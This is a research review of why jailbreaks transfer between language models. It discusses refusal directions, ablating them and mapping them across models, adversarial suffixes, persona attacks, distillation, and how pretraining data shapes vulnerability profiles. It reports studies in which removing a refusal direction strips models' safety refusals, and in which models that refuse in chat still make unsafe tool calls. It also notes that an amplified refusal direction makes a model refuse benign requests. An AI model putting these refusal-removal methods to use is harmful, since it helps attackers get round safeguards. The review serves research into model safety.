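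Neither test isolates the effect of representations, because distillation also copies behaviour. A student that imitates a teacher's answers may pick up how readily the teacher goes along with odd requests, and its representations may become more similar to the teacher's only as a by-product. König, Kazmi and colleagues note in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* that a student trained only on harmless data may also acquire a teacher's undesirable traits, an effect called subliminal learning.

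We also can't tell from the timing whether similar representations cause transfer. Similarity rose sharply and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. But we might see the same mismatch if transfer depended instead on how much of the teacher's behaviour the student had copied.

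The experiments show that one model can take on some of another's strengths and weaknesses without seeing how the other responds to harmful requests, which matters if many companies distil from the same model. But they don't show what causes those traits to transfer, so they don't support the researchers' conclusion that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in models' representations, and not merely because safety training fails to cover unusual inputs.

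### Why personas transfer better than ciphers

The conference version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* also reports that personas transfer "far more often" than ciphers. The researchers interpret this to mean that natural-language attacks exploit a representation space that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of individual models. In the talk, Angell used "persona" broadly, to include requests that another model has rewritten to appeal to authority or claim an educational purpose.

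A simpler explanation is that models share the ability to understand a persona but not the ability to decode a cipher. A model that can't decode a request can't give a harmful answer to it, however poor its safety tuning. Almost all chat models can play a role, because developers train them to follow that kind of instruction.

An example from Angell's talk supports this. Someone removed the vowels from a harmful request, and the model didn't refuse but gave general advice on a related subject that was of no use to an attacker. The attack got past the model's refusal training but failed because the model had not fully understood the request. Nguyen and colleagues' translations into less common languages failed in the same way. How well a cipher seems to transfer therefore depends on whether the judge checks for refusals or for harmful content.

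Differences in success rates could also explain part of the gap. Angell said that personas were both the most successful attacks overall and the most transferable, and attacks that succeed more often will also transfer more often by chance. Researchers would need to show that personas transfer more often than their success rate predicts before concluding that they exploit something the models share.

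Shared ability can't fully explain why attacks transfer, though. Angell reports that the persona attack Qwen learned to resist worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models. Those that resisted it included Llama models with 70 billion parameters, which can follow a role-play. A model has to understand an attack to be vulnerable to it, but many models understand this one and still refuse.

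Researchers could test the two explanations by measuring how well each model decodes harmless text in the same cipher, then comparing only the models that decode it almost perfectly. If decoding ability explains the difference, ciphers should transfer between these models about as well as personas with the same success rate. If ciphers rely on the quirks of individual models, they should still transfer less well.

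Differences in ability might also explain why similarity predicted transfer better among large models. Small models don't understand some of the attacks, so those attacks fail for reasons unrelated to how the models were taught to refuse. Large models understand nearly all of the attacks, so their results are less noisy.

Angell suspects that jailbreaks exploit several different weaknesses, which would explain why nobody has found a single cause. Adversarial suffixes seem to suppress a model's internal signal for refusal. Personas seem to bring two aims of training, being helpful and being harmless, into conflict and make the model favour helpfulness. If so, two models could share the weakness that personas exploit but not the one that suffixes exploit.

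### Two networks that behave alike but differ inside

Distillation changes both representations and behaviour. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* separates them mathematically, with two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently.

The first network turns an input x into a representation φ(x), which is a list of H numbers. Its output is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights w:

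f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network transforms the representation with a matrix Q⁻¹, which could be a rotation, and changes its weights to Qᵀw to compensate. Its output is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

This is the same as the first network's output for every input. If an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ, the two networks still give the same output. Any attack on the input therefore transfers perfectly, whatever Q is.

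An attack on the internal numbers behaves differently. Suppose the attacker adds a list of numbers d directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · d, while the second network's output changes by

(Qᵀw) · d = w · (Qd)

The attack harms both networks equally only if w · (Qd) equals w · d, which almost never happens for a random rotation.

In the simplest case, each network represents text as two numbers. The first network outputs its first number. The second network's representation is rotated by a quarter turn, so the same information is in its second number, which it outputs. An attacker who adds 5 to the first number in both networks raises the first network's output by 5 but doesn't change the second's.

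With longer representations, a random rotation leaves very little of the attack's effect. If the attacker chooses the attack of a given size that works best on the first network, its effect on the second is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one. For a representation of H numbers, the average size of this effect is about √(2/(πH)) of the original. In Llama 3 8B, where H is 4,096, that is about 1.2%.

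The researchers acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they tested the idea on three kinds of model. They started with ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Attacks on the pixels transferred, but attacks on an internal layer mostly did not. The first layer was a partial exception, possibly because the classifiers' representations had not yet diverged much. Designing an attack against as many as seven classifiers at once didn't seem to help it transfer.

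For language models, the researchers used soft prompts. A soft prompt is a series of number lists, 80 in this case, that an attacker inserts where the numbers converted from words would normally go. Soft prompts made on one model almost never worked on models from other developers. They were also unreliable on the models they were made for, with results that varied a great deal between runs, which limits what we can conclude.

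Soft prompts did transfer consistently among 13 versions of one small Llama model, most of them produced by fine-tuning it on three different datasets. To see why, the researchers compared the models' representations of the same texts in two ways. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers align in direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares the overall arrangement of the texts and ignores rotation.

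| | Average cosine similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 |
| Models from different developers | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Some models from different developers therefore had nearly the same arrangement by CKA but almost unrelated directions, which is close to the situation in the proof. However, Gröger and colleagues found that measures of the whole arrangement, including CKA, give inflated scores, so the highest scores may exaggerate how alike these models are.

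Representations can also help predict which ordinary jailbreaks will transfer between closely related models. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained a simple program to predict, from the original model's representation of a prompt, whether the prompt would also work on a fine-tuned copy. For copies of a Llama 2 chat model, the program was right at least about 75% of the time, even on a copy left out of its training. But those copies inherited nearly everything from the same model, including its safety tuning, so this is weak evidence about models from different companies.

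The third test involved vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. In 2024, two research teams, led by Schaeffer and Rando, reported that images altered to jailbreak one of these models did not seem to work on others. In the models studied here, one component turns the image into numbers, and a second component, called the projector, converts those numbers into a form the language model can use. Projectors differ from model to model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* argues that an altered image therefore acts like an attack on a model's internal numbers, even though the attacker changes only the input.

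The researchers made text suffixes using two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the target. The suffixes tended to transfer better to models built on the same language model, while sharing a vision component made little or no difference. The researchers also bypassed the projector and directly optimised the numbers it normally passes to the language model. Those attacks transferred too, so the projector seems to be what stops image attacks from transferring. But *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that image attacks can transfer if they aim for the meaning of a harmful answer instead of its exact words.

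A closely related paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, calls geometric alignment "the deciding mechanism" in transfer. This applies to attacks on a model's internal numbers, and to images if they act in the same way, but not to jailbreaks written in words. The paper suggests that text is different because it enters models through a shared tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. But jailbreaks also transfer between models from different companies, which often have different tokenizers and share only the text itself as input.

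### Are similar representations necessary?

The two lines of research seem to disagree, since one links transfer to similar representations and the other shows perfect transfer between networks whose representations differ. Part of the disagreement is about what "similar" means. Angell and colleagues' overlap score ignores rotation, so if Q is a rotation, the two networks in the proof have an overlap of 1, the score for identical representations.

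But Q can stretch the representation as well as rotate it, and stretching can change the neighbours. Suppose a network represents three prompts as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The nearest neighbour of the first prompt is the second. A second network multiplies the first number by ten and divides the weight on that number by ten, so its outputs are the same. Its representations are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 2), so the first prompt's nearest neighbour is now the third. With enough prompts and enough stretching, two networks could have a low overlap score even though every attack on the input transfers perfectly between them. So transfer doesn't strictly require similar representations, even in the looser sense of having the same neighbours.

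Similarity on harmless text isn't enough for attacks to transfer either. The comparison between the Llama model before and after refusal training suggests this, as does the fact that models trained in the same way from different starting points can break on different jailbreaks (Chang et al.).

For an attack on the input to transfer, the two models only need to respond to it in the same way. But this explanation is almost circular, because a jailbreak that transfers is by definition one to which both models give a harmful answer. The proof assumes that the two networks agree on every possible input, including attacks. Real models agree on most ordinary requests, and we want to know why they also agree on strange ones that neither company prepared for.

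Similar representations could partly explain why attacks transfer. A model tends to treat a new input like the familiar inputs with the closest representations. If two models represent a poem about a forbidden subject much like other poems, and unlike the blunt requests they learned to refuse, both may answer it. If only one model represents the poem this way, the two might respond differently to it even if they respond alike to every familiar request. The correlation that Angell and colleagues found is consistent with this explanation, but shared training data or shared safety tuning could also produce it.

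A better test would compare pairs of models that agree equally often on ordinary requests but have different overlap scores. If attacks still transferred better between the pairs with higher overlap, similar behaviour on ordinary requests could not be the whole explanation. Researchers could also train a copy of a model to give the same answers to ordinary requests while changing which texts it places close together, then test whether attacks developed on the original still work on the copy. The success of an attack like the poem probably depends most on where each model places it relative to the requests that model has learned to refuse. A score based only on harmless prompts cannot measure this.

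## Is refusal built the same way inside different models?

If two models use the same internal mechanism to refuse, an attack that weakens refusal in one should often weaken it in the other. In 2024 researchers described a simple internal pattern, the refusal direction, that strongly affects whether a model refuses. Others have since transferred refusal directions from one model to another with some success, but have also found failures to refuse that a single direction doesn't explain.

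### How researchers find a refusal direction

Researchers give a model a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and record its representation of each prompt at a particular layer. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

refusal direction = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

Suppose a model represents each prompt as two numbers. Forbidden questions about conjuring tricks average (6, 3) and permitted questions average (2, 3). The difference is (4, 0), so the refusal direction involves only the first number. Removing the direction sets the first number to zero for every prompt. Adding it raises the first number by 4, which makes a permitted question look like a forbidden one.

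In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They calculated many candidate directions for each model, from different layers and token positions, and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers when the researchers removed the direction. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

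The size of the effect varied. Removing the direction worked on 79% of a standard set of harmful requests in Qwen 7B. In Llama 2 7B, it worked on 23% with the model's standard system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 80% without it.

These results don't show that the 13 models have the same refusal mechanism. Subtracting two averages gives a direction in any model, and we can't directly compare directions from different models. A better test is to map one model's refusal direction into another model's activation space and see whether it still controls refusal there.

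### Rebuilding one model's refusal inside another

*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) uses shared concepts to translate one model's refusal direction into another's. The method finds directions for the same 20 concepts in both models, such as mathematics, legal language and safety warnings. It describes the first model's refusal direction as a weighted mixture of these concepts, then builds the same mixture from the second model's concept directions. If the first model's refusal were 0.6 parts safety warning and 0.3 parts legal language, the method would combine the second model's directions in those proportions.

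Cristofano tested eight pairs of models, including pairs from different families and with different architectures. The second model in each pair refused 92% to 99% of harmful requests at first, and 0% to 14% after the removal of the rebuilt direction. Scores in mathematics and coding barely changed. For one pair, Cristofano also ran controls:

| What was removed from the second model | Change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
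|---|---|
| The rebuilt refusal direction | −81.0 |
| A random direction | −2.1 |
| The rebuilt direction, at mismatched layers | −5.6 |
| A direction rebuilt for mathematics instead of refusal | +1.2 |

The effect is large and specific to refusal, but two of the 20 concepts weaken the conclusion. Cristofano states that the method uses no harmful prompts or examples of refusal from the second model, yet one concept contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, and another contrasts compliant answers with refusals. Anyone with those contrasts could find much of the second model's refusal direction without the first model. None of the controls rules this out, but repeating the experiment without those two concepts could. The paper also describes sampling 300 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 according to Arditi and colleagues, so the evaluation is hard to reconstruct.

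### Refusal in models without attention

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to look back at any earlier token. State-space models carry a running summary of the text and update it with each new token, instead of using attention. If refusal depended on attention, a transformer's refusal direction should have no equivalent in a state-space model.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, gave the same prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer, and Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model. They calculated the rotation that best aligns the two models' representations, used it to map Llama's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba, and removed the mapped direction. Unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 10.5% to 44.0%. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction instead raised them to 41.5%, so the direction from Llama worked about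 as well.

They repeated the test on RWKV-6, which also works without attention, and on Zamba2, which combines attention with state-space layers.

| Model and part changed | Unsafe answers before | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space part | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention part | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

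The evidence is strong for Falcon-Mamba and the state-space part of Zamba2. For RWKV-6, a random direction produced more than half of the increase, which suggests that almost any interference makes that model less safe. The result for Zamba2's attention part is too small to be conclusive.

Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a rotation can't create a match that isn't there, because it turns a set of representations without reshaping it. But for any two directions, some rotation turns one into the other. They fitted their rotation to both harmful and harmless prompts, so it could have lined up the contrast between the two even if the models had little else in common.

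Two checks make this less likely. When the rotation was fitted to mismatched prompts, a detector of harmful requests carried over from Llama did worse than guessing. When a whole category of prompts was left out, the Llama detector did almost as well on it as Falcon-Mamba's own (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.78 in the hardest case). Fitting the rotation only to harmless text would be a stricter test.

The Falcon-Mamba result shows that this form of refusal doesn't require attention, but not where the similarity comes from, since all of these models learned from human text and then learned to refuse.

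### How adversarial suffixes weaken refusal

An attacker who can only write prompts can't remove a direction from a model, but a prompt can weaken the refusal signal. In their study of adversarial suffixes, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues measured three quantities that predict transfer better than similarity of meaning does:

- the refusal signal of the request alone, which is how far its representation extends along the refusal direction;
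- the push, which is how much the suffix reduces that signal;
- the sideways shift, which is how far the suffix moves the representation in all other directions.

For example, suppose a representation consists of two numbers and the refusal direction runs along the first. A request has the representation (5, 1), and adding a suffix changes it to (2, 5). The request's refusal signal is 5 before the suffix is added. The push is 3, the drop in the first number, and the sideways shift is 4, the change in the second.

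The researchers tested each suffix on requests it was not made for, giving 990,000 combinations per model. They then estimated how each quantity affects the odds of success. In the table, each quantity is measured in standard deviations, and a positive number means that higher values go with more success.

| Model | Refusal signal of request | Push | Sideways shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
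| Vicuna | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama 2 | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Suffixes from Llama 3.2 tried on Qwen 2.5 | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 |

These numbers are changes in the log odds of success. When the other two quantities are at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger multiplies the odds by about 21 on Qwen (e^3.05) but only about 3 on Llama 3.2. A larger push raises the odds on every model, while a sideways shift raises them on two and lowers them on two. Weakening refusal is therefore the most consistent effect of successful suffixes.

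The evidence on transfer between different companies' models is much more limited. It covers only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen, and too few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 for any of the three quantities to have a significant effect in that direction.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues also tested whether changing these quantities changes the success rate. When they made the search favor suffixes that produce a larger push on Llama 3.2, success rose from 1.4% to at most 2.1%. Rewording requests to lower their refusal signal also made suffixes more successful, but the correlation was weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2). These experiments support a causal role for refusal, but a much smaller one than the regressions might suggest. They don't explain why a suffix found on one model weakens refusal in another.

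### Do readable attacks work the same way?

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery compared unreadable suffixes with personas, poems and other readable jailbreaks. For each type, they calculated a jailbreak vector, the average difference between a model's representations of the same requests with and without the jailbreak. They then subtracted one type's vector while the model answered jailbreak prompts that had already succeeded, including prompts of other types.

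The experiments, described in full in a 2024 preprint, covered four older open-weight models. When the researchers subtracted a jailbreak vector, at most 14% of the attacks still worked on average, and for most vectors the figure was below 5%. With a random vector of the same size, 57% to 71% still worked. The vector from poems left at most 4% of attacks working on any model. The vector from unreadable suffixes stopped every attack tested on the three models where the researchers used it.

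This suggests that very different jailbreaks have a similar effect inside a given model, but that effect may simply be that the model stops refusing. If every successful jailbreak lowers the refusal signal, every jailbreak vector contains that drop, and subtracting any of them restores refusal. The jailbreaks could still lower the signal in different ways. The researchers also tested each vector only in the model it came from, so the results don't show that different models share a mechanism.

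They examined whether jailbreaks work by making a request seem less harmful to the model. Successful jailbreaks did reduce the internal signal of harm in most of the models, but larger reductions were not clearly linked to more success. *JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, reports a similar pattern for seven kinds of attack on five models. The attacks moved the models' internal representations of harmful prompts closer to those of harmless ones, weakened components that promote refusal and strengthened components that promote agreement.

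This seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' finding that signs of harmful content stay strong during a successful jailbreak. Both can be true if a model represents harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse. A jailbreak could then weaken the link between the two, and different measurements would detect different parts of the process.

The refusal direction may not fully explain why persona attacks work. Bosco and Srinivasan strengthened this direction in Falcon-Mamba whenever a detector flagged a prompt as harmful. The success rate fell from 98% to 5% for attacks that dictate the start of the answer and from 87% to 16.5% for fictional framing, but only from 81.5% to 30% for personas. Suppressing a second direction, for the persona, lowered that to 17.5%, but the same method failed on RWKV-6 and Zamba2. On Mistral 7B, strengthening refusal alone didn't help against personas.

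A common refusal direction would give attackers a common target, but the same prompt might not work on every model. A prompt has to lower the refusal signal far enough, and models differ in how strong that signal is and how they react to a given story or persona. All of these experiments also require access to a model's internals, so they provide little evidence about the closed models that resisted most attacks in the large transfer studies.

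### When a model refuses in words but still acts

If one direction controlled refusal in general, a model that refuses a request in chat should also refuse to carry it out with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appeared as plain chat and in versions where the model could call tools, for example to make a bank transfer or change a student's grade. The researchers counted a call as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by leaving out a required authorization.

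They then measured how often a model made an unsafe call after refusing the matching request in chat. They also restored the refusal signal to its chat level to see how many unsafe calls this would prevent.

| Model | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 52% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23% | 13% |
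| Gemma 3 27B | 13% | 90% |
| Command R 7B | 10% | 34% |

The refusal signal was weaker with tools than in chat for every model except Llama. A weak signal predicted unsafe calls on all five models, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.86. But restoring the signal prevented only a minority of unsafe calls on four of the models, and mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction carries only part of the tool setting's effect on behaviour.

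The tool versions of the prompts also differed in wording, so the tools may not be the only cause of the gap. The repair restored only one number at one layer, and refusal may also depend on other layers or directions.

The study also only partly reproduced the 2024 result. Removing the refusal direction made Command R, Mistral and Llama refuse less in chat, as expected. But removing it raised refusals from 78% to 94% on Qwen, and removing an adjusted version raised them from 66% to 100% on Gemma. The way the researchers chose the directions may explain this. They used the layer where average activations for harmful and harmless prompts differed most, whereas Arditi and colleagues tested which candidate direction controlled refusal. Only Command R's direction passed the earlier study's check that removing it leaves harmless behaviour nearly unchanged. The Qwen and Gemma results are therefore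 weak evidence against a refusal direction in those models, but they show that comparing averages alone doesn't reliably find one.

### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including dangerous requests, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In the Gemma model it examined, two directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost unrelated.

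Yet adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed how they phrased the refusals. Removing the safety direction was more selective. It nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues also broke the representations into simpler features and found that many kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while each kind also has some of its own.

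This may explain why so many vectors derived from one jailbreak also work against others. If several directions make a model more likely to refuse in general, a vector can stop an attack without reversing what is specific to that attack.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared safety refusals with refusals for lack of knowledge. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: one that a model should refuse as unsafe, one that it can't answer because it lacks the knowledge, and an answerable version of each. At the layer where they matched best, the two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models. A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was right 80% to 86% of the time on refusals for lack of knowledge. A classifier trained on refusals for lack of knowledge was right only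 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

Part of what models share may therefore be a general way of declining requests, which any assistant needs, rather than a specific way of recognising danger. Mapping a refusal direction from one model to another could succeed because of this general part, even if the two models distinguished safe from dangerous requests differently. To test this, researchers could separately map the directions for safety refusals and for refusals due to missing knowledge, then check whether each controls only its own kind of refusal in the second model.

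### Does the similarity come from pretraining or tuning?

Base models refuse some harmful requests even before safety tuning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work that extracted a refusal direction from base models and found that a tuned model's direction also works in its base model. But the paper's own experiments show that tuning changes the refusal direction, so the base model's version has only a limited effect on the tuned model. Pretraining seems to provide a starting point that tuning then alters.

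The tuning method also affects a model's refusal direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tuned base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families by having them imitate good answers, imitate answers with written reasoning about safety, or learn from comparisons of better and worse answers. Each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those the other methods produced. In all three families, the directions from plain imitation and comparisons were more similar to each other than to the one from written reasoning. Similar tuning can therefore have similar effects on refusal in models with different pretraining.

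The three training methods also affected how vulnerable the models were to attack. On a set of jailbreaks and plain harmful requests, attacks succeeded 31% of the time on Gemma after plain imitation, 8% after training with written reasoning and never after training with comparisons. The comparisons covered only 11,179 prompts, while the other two methods used 20,000, but the results still clearly show that models with the same pretraining can differ greatly in how often attacks succeed.

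A large change in a refusal direction's angle may not mean that refusal has changed much, because Joad and colleagues found that quite different directions have similar effects. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) instead tested whether a refusal direction from an early stage of tuning still controlled refusal after later training. In four model families, it did so after all but one of the later training methods. Once a model has learned to refuse, further tuning may mostly preserve how it refuses.

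Testing different languages is another way to compare the effects of pretraining and safety tuning, because a model may learn a language in pretraining but receive little safety tuning in it. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to an earlier study of Qwen 2.5 14B. Refusal directions from languages in which the model refuses fairly reliably worked broadly in other languages, but those from languages in which it seldom refuses did not reliably control refusal in any language. This suggests that understanding a language is not enough to produce a working refusal direction in it. But languages with little safety tuning usually have little pretraining text too, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects.

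Most plausibly, pretraining teaches models to distinguish harmful text from harmless text, and tuning connects that distinction to refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem found that the earliest layers already affected refusal in nearly all of their tuned models. This offers some support, since we would expect it if the models inherited a concept of harm from pretraining. Different companies' models could then share both the concept and the general act of refusing, yet differ in which prompts they refuse.

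## Do attacks transfer because models were pretrained on similar text?

If models learn what harmful text looks like during pretraining, they may learn it from the same web pages. Separately trained models would then learn many of the same associations, such as blunt questions about weapons with danger, or bedtime stories with harmlessness. An attack that exploits one of these associations in one model should also work on others, most reliably on those pretrained on the same text. For text, this is the closest equivalent to the non-robust features explanation.

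### How much text models share

Public training sets overlap partly because many are built from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *RedPajama* (2024) describes C4, one of the first large web datasets, as a filtered version of this archive. RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, the dataset introduced in *DataComp-LM* (2024), are also filtered versions of it. The datasets differ mainly in how they were filtered. According to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), C4's makers used fixed rules, while the makers of the newer Nemotron-CC used several models to sort pages by quality.

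Datasets also share documents. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that half of the distinct documents in RedPajama come from C4, and that half of those in OpenWebText also appear in The Pile, which includes OpenWebText as a source. But the overlap falls quickly towards zero when more than two datasets are compared at once. *RefinedGAW* (2026) reports that 88% of the documents in a specialised collection from German academic websites had no likely near-copy in the other German datasets it checked.

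These figures count copies of documents, so they may understate how much models learn in common. A model can learn how people write recipes, threats or fairy tales from many different pages, so two models trained on datasets with no page in common could still learn much the same thing.

Outsiders can't measure how much the training data of commercial models overlaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was 40, and seven large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, averaged 36. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Companies also train on licensed text, their own users' data and text written by other models, which may overlap less between companies than text from the public web does.

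### An experiment with 150 models

Companies keep their training data private, so the best evidence comes from models that researchers trained themselves. Chang and colleagues used DataDecide, a public set of base models made for comparing training data.

1. They took 25 data recipes. A recipe is a source dataset together with choices about how to filter and mix it.
2. For each recipe, they took three base models with 1 billion parameters. Each had its own pretraining run on 100 billion tokens, with a different random starting point and the text in a different order.
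3. They put each of the 75 base models through the same safety tuning twice, changing only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models.
4. They gave every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, collected 20 answers to each, and used a classifier called WildGuard to label each answer as a refusal or not.
5. They calculated how closely the vulnerability profiles of every two models correlate.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of how often a model complies with a prompt. A model that complies half the time might do so in 8 answers out of 20, or in 12. Because of this noise, even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. To correct for it, the researchers first measured how well each model agrees with itself. They calculated one profile from its odd-numbered answers and another from its even-numbered ones. If the correlation between these two is h, the reliability of the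 full profile is

reliability = 2h / (1 + h)

They then divided the raw correlation between two models by the highest value that the noise allows:

corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Among 12 models made from one recipe, the raw correlation between two tunings of the same run averaged 0.930. The models' reliabilities were about 0.945, so the corrected correlation is 0.930 / 0.945, or 0.984.

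### Same text, different weaknesses

| What two models have in common, besides safety tuning | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173. Changing the recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run.

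We can use these correlations to estimate roughly how much of the variation in profiles comes from each source. Suppose each profile is the sum of four independent parts: one common to all the models, and one each from the recipe, the run and the order of the tuning examples. If every model's profile varies by the same amount, the correlation between two models equals the share of that variation they have in common. About 78% of the variation is then common to all 150 models, 3% comes from the recipe, 17% from the run and 2% from the order of the tuning examples.

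The 25 recipes are fairly similar, so the 3% doesn't mean that pretraining text hardly matters. They come from five families of dataset (C4, Dolma, FineWeb, DCLM and Falcon's RefinedWeb), all of which contain text from Common Crawl. Sixteen of the recipes are versions of DCLM or Dolma, or mixtures of the two. Models with different recipes were still trained mostly on English web pages, and some were trained on many of the same pages.

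Results from the most unusual recipe suggest that text matters more when it differs more. This recipe keeps only the 3% of DCLM's documents that a classifier for educational text ranks highest. Its models had an average correlation of 0.794 with each other across runs, but only 0.647 with models from other recipes. For this recipe, changing the text lowered the correlation by 0.146, almost as much as changing the run did (0.179).

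Pretraining text also affects a model's profile. Chang and colleagues compared each model's profile with those of models from other runs and correctly identified the recipe for 24 of 50 models, where guessing would get about two right. Identifying the run was much easier. Given one of a run's two tunings, they picked out the other from among all 75 runs every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 randomly chosen prompts.

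Errors by the classifier, WildGuard, could have exaggerated the effect of sharing a run, because two tunings of one run write very similar answers and it might make the same mistake on both. WildGuard counted 53% of answers as compliance, but the researchers put the true figure at about 28% after checking against human labels. Two of them therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote which. By their labels, sharing a run raised the uncorrected correlation by 0.156, compared with 0.203 by WildGuard's labels on the same answers. The human estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 0.036 to 0.294), but the effect doesn't seem to come from the classifier.

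### What all the models have in common

The large common part matters most for transfer. Chang and colleagues tested how well strong attacks transfer by taking the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and trying them on others. They chose these prompts using half of the first model's answers and measured its compliance on the other half, so that lucky prompts would not inflate its score. A second tuning of the same run complied 99% as often as the first model, a model from another run of the same recipe 93% as often, and a model from a different recipe 92% as often.

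By the same classifier, these models complied with the average jailbreak prompt 53% of the time, so a randomly chosen tenth of the prompts would score at least 53%. The 92% for strong attacks is far above that baseline. A typical model complied at least nine times in ten with about 22% of prompts. A prompt that met this standard on one model also met it 75% of the time on another tuning of the same run, 61% on another run of the same recipe and 59% on a different recipe.

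Only 0.4% of prompts broke each of the 150 models at least nine times in ten, and another 0.4% broke none of them more than one time in ten. An attack can work well on nearly every model in a large group and still be unreliable on a few.

The ranking of attacks is less stable than their strength. Among 91 jailbreak templates written by people, the one that worked best on a model was also the best on another model tuned from the same pretraining run 67% of the time. On a model from another run of the same recipe, it was the best only 27% of the time, though that is still far more than the 1% we would expect if the templates' strengths on the two models were unrelated. The best template can change even when attacks transfer well. For example, if one template works 95% of the time on model A and 88% on model B, and another works 93% and 91% of the time, the best template differs between the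 models, but an attacker could use either one on both.

Larger leads can also reverse. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order was reversed 2% of the time on another tuning of the same run and 25% of the time on another run of the same recipe. A team that tests attacks on a single model may therefore learn which attacks are strong without reliably learning which is strongest.

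### Why removing attack strength widens the gap

Much of the agreement between models arises because some templates and requests work well on almost any model. To subtract this general strength, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts that combine the 91 templates with 300 harmful requests, and fitted for each model

compliance rate = average + strength of template + ease of request + remainder

The remainder is the part that depends on the particular combination of template and question. Suppose a story about a retired magician is a strong template on every model, and models readily answer questions about coin tricks. The remainder measures whether the story works unusually well for coin tricks compared with card tricks.

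Sharing a run raised the correlation on these prompts by 0.210 before the adjustment and by 0.525 in the remainders. The same rough calculation as before explains the increase.

| Source of variation | Before the adjustment | In the remainders |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all models | 74% | 36% |
| Data recipe | 3% | 6% |
| Pretraining run | 21% | 53% |
| Order of tuning examples | 2% | 5% |

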